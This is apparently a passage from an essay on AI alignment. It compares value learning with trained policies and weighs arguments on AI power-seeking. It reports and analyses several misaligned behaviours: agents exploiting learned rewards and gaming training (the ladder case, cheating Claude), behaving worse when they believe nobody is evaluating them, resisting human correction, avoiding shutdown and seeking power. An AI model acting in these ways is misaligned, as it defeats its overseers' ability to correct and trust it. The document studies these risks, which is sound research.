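If a policy trained directly to act well ends up searching for plans that serve an implicit goal, then according to premise 4 it will fail in the same way as a system with a written objective, and its developers will have gained no safety by avoiding one. This premise needs a separate argument, because two optimisers can differ in the sources of their mistakes, how widely they search, and the beliefs they use to judge plans. One may also be easier for people to correct.

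### An objective that mistakes means for ends

In value learning, the system infers an objective from people's choices, but people often choose something for what it leads to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a system that confuses means with ends even slightly can end up with the worst possible behaviour.

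Their example has three states. An agent earns nothing in the "common state", loses a point for every step at the "instrumental goal", and earns a large reward at the "terminal goal", which it can reach only through the instrumental one. It then returns to the common state, where each attempt to leave has a small chance of success. People want the highest average reward, so the agent should keep repeating this cycle.

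Suppose the terminal goal is worth 100 points and the agent spends 98 steps in the common state on an average round. A round then takes 100 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.99 per step. Suppose also that the learned objective is correct except that it awards 5 points at the instrumental goal. Going round then earns 1.05 per step by the learned objective, while standing still at the instrumental goal earns 5. A system that maximises this objective will therefore stay at the instrumental goal forever and never go on to the terminal goal, losing a point per step by the true objective.

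Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by mixing the true reward r with the value V of each state, which also counts the rewards the state leads to. Apart from rescaling, which doesn't affect the agent's choices, the learned reward is

(1 − β) × r + β × V,

where β is the degree of confusion. With the numbers above, V is 0 in the common state, about 97 at the instrumental goal and about 99 at the terminal goal. The instrumental goal scores almost as high as the terminal one because it is only a step away. The agent gets stuck once β is just over 2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β above zero, however small, the same thing happens if the final reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

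Ordinary methods can produce much more confusion than that. One common method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes they pick the clip with more reward. If people also consider where a clip leads, and each clip shows a single step from the same starting point, the method learns V itself, so β is 1. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and V.

An agent behaved similarly in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent, which learned its reward from people's judgements, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Staying let it collect the learned reward indefinitely, whereas it could finish the level only once.

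The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of confusion to be too strict for most real settings. The failure also requires a valuable state that the agent can't revisit often and a stepping stone where it can stay indefinitely. But many tasks that people want finished have both features. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that keeps getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, because its learned reward counts each success and curing the patient would end the rewards.

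A policy that imitated good players would not stop on the ladder, since good players don't. But avoiding a written objective isn't enough to prevent this error, because the agent in Montezuma's Revenge was a trained policy and learned the mistake from its training reward.

### A goal that nobody stated

A learned policy can also acquire a wrong goal from a correct reward (goal misgeneralisation). David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In new environments with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many, then caused deforestation where there were fewer.

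The ladder and key failures look alike because both agents treated a means as an end, but they need different remedies. Better information about what people value might have got the game-playing agent off the ladder. The key collector already had a correct reward, so it needed more varied training.

If developers learn an objective from people and then train a policy to maximise it, the objective may be wrong, and the policy may also learn to pursue something else that correlated with it in training. Developers who write the search themselves and have it optimise the learned objective avoid the second problem. So if directly trained policies do become optimisers, value learning with a handwritten search has one advantage over them, which is that the developers chose what it searches for.

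### How widely the system searches

Suppose a system has 1,000 possible plans for a task. One is disastrous, but the system's own criterion gives it the highest score. If the system draws k different plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score, it will carry out the disastrous plan whenever it draws that plan, which happens with probability k/1,000.

| Plans compared | Chance of disaster in one decision | Chance of at least one in 100 independent decisions |
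|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 1% | 63% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

This calculation is the same whether people inferred the criterion or training produced it. A policy that considers ten plans is 100 times safer in a single decision than a planner that considers all of them, even if both are optimisers with the same mistaken criterion. This advantage shrinks gradually as the policy considers more plans. It also shrinks as the policy makes more decisions, because the small risk in each one adds up.

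A policy that learned from people, however, will mostly generate plans that people would think of rather than random ones, and those may seldom include the disastrous one. If each plan had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the disastrous one, comparing ten plans would carry a risk of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the figure in the table. Reinforcement learning on outcomes can weaken this protection by making the policy more likely to generate unusual but high-scoring plans.

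Written planners also have a practical advantage here, because their developers can set the number of plans to ten. In a learned optimiser, training determines how widely the policy searches, and possibly nobody knows how many plans it considers.

### Whose beliefs judge a plan

In 2018, Abram Demski described a difference between the approaches that remains even when both systems optimise explicitly and know exactly what people value. To choose an action, a system needs a utility function and also beliefs about what each action will lead to. A value learner combines the person's utilities with its own beliefs. It picks the action a with the highest

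sum over outcomes s of P_AI(s | a) × U(s),

where U(s) is how much the person values s and P_AI(s | a) is how likely the AI thinks s is if it does a. In Demski's version of policy alignment, the system uses the person's beliefs as well, and picks the action with the highest

sum over outcomes s of P_person(s | a) × U(s).

Suppose an urgent plan is worth +100 if it works and −100 if it fails, and doing nothing is worth 0. The AI thinks the plan has a 95% chance of working, while the person thinks it has a 5% chance. The value learner goes ahead because the plan's expected value is 90 under the AI's beliefs, while the policy-aligned system does nothing because it is −90 under the person's. Demski thinks doing nothing is the right response if there is no time to find out who is right.

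Policy alignment is safer than value learning if the AI is overconfident, but does worse if it isn't. Demski responds to this drawback by pointing out that people can trust beliefs other than their own. If a person expects the AI to be well calibrated about some subject, she will approve of it acting on its own beliefs there. Policy alignment then gives the same result as value learning, but only where she has reason to trust the AI.

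Learning beliefs and values together also has a technical advantage, because the same choices can fit many combinations of the two. In Demski's example, an agent that values love ignores evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think it almost impossible that love isn't real, or it may not care what happens in that case, and it would make the same choices either way. A value learner has to work out which explanation is correct before it can replace the agent's beliefs with its own, but Demski's system doesn't have to separate beliefs from values.

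### Omega's box

Demski's stranger example involves Omega, a very good predictor common in decision theory puzzles. Omega puts money in a box, and the AI can press a button to take all of it or half. Omega puts in $1,000 if it predicts the AI will take half, and $10 otherwise. The AI starts with a large database of mathematical proofs, including one that establishes exactly what Omega does.

The value learner therefore knows how much is in the box, and taking all of a known sum always beats taking half. Omega predicts this, so the box contains $10, and the value learner gets $10.

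The person the AI is working for hasn't seen the proof, and may regard the AI's choice as evidence of what Omega predicted. Suppose she thinks Omega is right 90% of the time. Then taking half has an expected value of 0.9 × $500 + 0.1 × $5 = $450.50, and taking everything has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $109. A policy-aligned system uses her beliefs, so it takes half, and it gets $500 if Omega predicted correctly. She would have to think Omega was right less than about 67% of the time to prefer taking everything. (Somebody who thinks the choice is irrelevant to a box that is already full would also want it all, and the system would then take it all.)

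Rohin Shah objected that the value learner in this story is bad at maximising the utility function, and that decision theory is the study of how to do this well. If Omega's action depends on the AI's choice and the AI has a proof of what Omega does, the proof also settles the choice, so the AI has nothing left to decide. Without the proof, a value learner with a good decision theory could take half and get the $500 too.

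Demski replied that the AI might not recognise that the proof settles its own choice, especially if Omega reasons from different axioms. It could then know Omega's prediction without knowing what it will do, and so fail to see any connection between the two. He agreed that removing the proof from the AI's starting beliefs would help. But somebody has to decide how much to remove, since an AI that starts with too few beliefs can't understand its situation. He proposed the person's beliefs as the natural stopping point.

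Shah's other objections are more practical. If an AI knows the winning lottery numbers but can't explain how it knows them, he would want it to buy the ticket, even though its owner would expect to lose money. Demski thought it should buy only if the owner trusts its beliefs about lotteries. Shah also wondered how such a system could outperform people without having better beliefs than theirs. It might explain its plan and change the person's mind, but then it is aligned with something it can manipulate. Demski answered that it can still search much harder than the person can for plans that look good by her beliefs, and can use a planning program she trusts.

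The Omega example shows that the two rules can differ, but people rarely face such predictors, and Shah's reply suggests that a better value learner might remove the difference. The urgent plan matters more for safety because it requires only that an AI and a person disagree, without any unusual decision theory.

Even a policy-aligned system offers limited protection, because it has to use its own beliefs to estimate the person's. A thorough search can exploit errors in that estimate, just as it can exploit errors in an approval-directed agent's predictions. Demski thinks this problem is less serious than the value learner's, because a system that knows people would strongly disagree with a plan won't carry it out. But he is describing an explicit rule that somebody would have to build. His argument doesn't imply that a learned optimiser will judge its plans by people's beliefs unless training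 makes it do so.

### Reading the objective and correcting it

People can examine a learned objective more easily when it is a separate part of the system. Developers can show it a situation and see what score it gives, even though it may be a neural network that nobody can read line by line. In a video of the Montezuma's Revenge agent, the learned reward is high as the agent moves up the ladder, which is a strong clue to why the agent stayed there. The key collector had no separate part that scored outcomes, so its trainers had to find out what it was pursuing by watching it in a new environment.

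This advantage is one of degree. Nobody can check the score of every situation, and a search may find one that nobody thought of. Methods for looking inside policies are also improving. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that its researchers can identify tens of millions of features in a Claude model that correspond to ideas people understand. He hopes such methods will show what a model would do in situations nobody can test. But a list of ideas doesn't specify an objective, so researchers would still need to find out which outcomes a model favours.

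A separate objective also gives people an obvious place to make corrections. Benjamin Van Roy, who also worked on the three-state example, retells the story of King Midas in his lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025). Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The story could have ended well if the genie had been uncertain about what the king wanted and had asked whether he meant food too. Van Roy recommends systems that keep learning about the reward as they act, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences.

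Correcting one mistake may only lead to another. If developers stop rewarding the AI therapist for one-minute successes, it may settle on some other step towards a cure. Demski also points out that a value learner that is very confident in its plan can conclude that people are being irrational and resist their correction. A policy-aligned system might think the same plan was good but predict that people would want it to give way on principle, though he doesn't claim that it always would.

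Developers correct a learned policy by training it further, and the effects are hard to predict. Amodei describes an experiment in which Claude was told not to cheat but could do so in its training environments. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, which he attributes to Claude concluding that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved this by asking it to cheat whenever it could, because that would help the company understand the environments. Nobody could have found this solution by identifying the model's goal and changing it.

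A planner with a learned objective usually stays competent in new situations. It tends to seek the outcomes that the objective scores highest, which may be those where people have tested the objective least. If a learned policy is also an optimiser, it can pursue the wrong outcome just as competently.

Amodei is fairly optimistic about how models will behave in new situations, because Anthropic increasingly finds that training a model's character carries over well. He adds that there is no way to know for sure. One reason is that ordinary tests may not resemble real use. A model behaved worse when Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

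### From optimising to seeking power

A wrong goal could still be a modest problem if the system pursued it modestly. The argument for catastrophe therefore adds instrumental convergence, on which almost any goal gives an optimiser a reason to seek power. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Certain things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
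- They would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

The argument depends on the last claim, which evidence for the first doesn't establish. An agent's other values can outweigh the usefulness of power, as they do for people who want money but don't rob banks.

He examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which is often cited as formal support for power-seeking. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down or move to one of three other final states. If we know nothing about its goals, each of the four states is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a 75% chance of preferring not to shut down. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour keeping more options open.

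Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering humanity, and that Turner and colleagues only conjecture that their agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. He also imagines developers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. With nine dream states and three others, the same counting method gives a 75% chance that the agent prefers Dreamland. Either developers can solve the problem by adding Dreamland, which seems too easy, or an intelligent agent would treat all the dream states as much the same. In the second case, we can't predict much about what the agent will want by counting states.

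Thorstad's deeper objection is that agents don't get their goals at random. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob, blackmail or murder her. There are 24 ways to rank these four actions, and 18 of them put a crime first. That doesn't make him 75% likely to be a criminal, because his ranking came from his upbringing rather than a random draw.

This is a good objection to counting goals, but training that isn't random can still favour power, as in the example of the courier and the master key. Thorstad doubts that mistakes in training would become catastrophic, because language models understand human values much better than the simple agents that collected keys. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about optimisers, because a system can know what people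 value without acting on it, and GPT-4o was answering a question rather than carrying out a long task. Much more capable agents understood people and still attacked Hugging Face, though they weren't trying to disempower humanity.

Amodei grants that power helps with many tasks and that a model might generalise this lesson from training, but he denies that it inevitably will. In his view, people who argue that it will are treating a vague claim about incentives as proof. They also assume that models pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal", whereas Anthropic finds that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motives from pretraining. Later training seems mostly to select among these motives, and it can teach a model how to do a task as well as what to achieve.

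He still thinks the danger is real. Models develop many strange behaviours. Some will be persistent and some destructive, and as models become more capable, a few might be both. For example, a model might imitate rebellious AIs from science fiction, or have a power-hungry personality without having calculated that power would be useful. This version of the danger would remain even if a policy were shown not to be a learned optimiser with a single goal.

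The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *on the adolescence of technology* that nobody needs to assume a single goal, because power is useful for any goal or complicated mixture of goals that it doesn't directly contradict. He expects models' psychological complexity to fall away as they become more capable, because he sees it as a way of coping with their limitations. He cites as a precedent skilled people, who come to act close to optimally within their specialities. Amodei could answer that such people usually keep their other motives outside those specialities.

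A commenter on the reply quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would behave like one with a single goal. If the value of each thing levels off at a different rate, almost all resources eventually go to whatever levels off most slowly. Suppose an agent divides its resources between paperclips and staples, and values them at log(paperclips) + √staples, with each item using one unit. Paperclips make up about 18% of what it makes with 100 units, but only 0.2% with a million. The mathematics is right for an agent that values amounts of things and can keep acquiring more. It doesn't cover an agent whose values include how it acts, such as not deceiving people. Amodei claims that training can give models such values.

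Other readers disagreed about whether the useful systems would be the dangerous ones. One argued that an AI that doesn't seek power won't be powerful enough for what people want, and that somebody else could easily build a stronger one that does. Another answered, much as MacDermott did about GPUs, that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would help it finish a program and still write the program instead. Such an agent would be an optimiser only in a limited sense.

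Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partly defends the link between goals and power. It assumes that agents maximise expected utility, although Tarsney is sceptical of arguments that optimisation will make them do so. On that assumption, it concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because without knowing the agent's goals we can't always say which option gives it more power. For instance, whether a courier would do better to control a warehouse or a fleet of vans depends on what it wants to deliver. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also defends the link, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size yields "an incentive, not a prediction".

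Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would include the warehouse, the vans and almost everything else, so it would serve nearly any goal. The same optimiser may therefore be much more dangerous where it could realistically take control than where it could gain only a little power.
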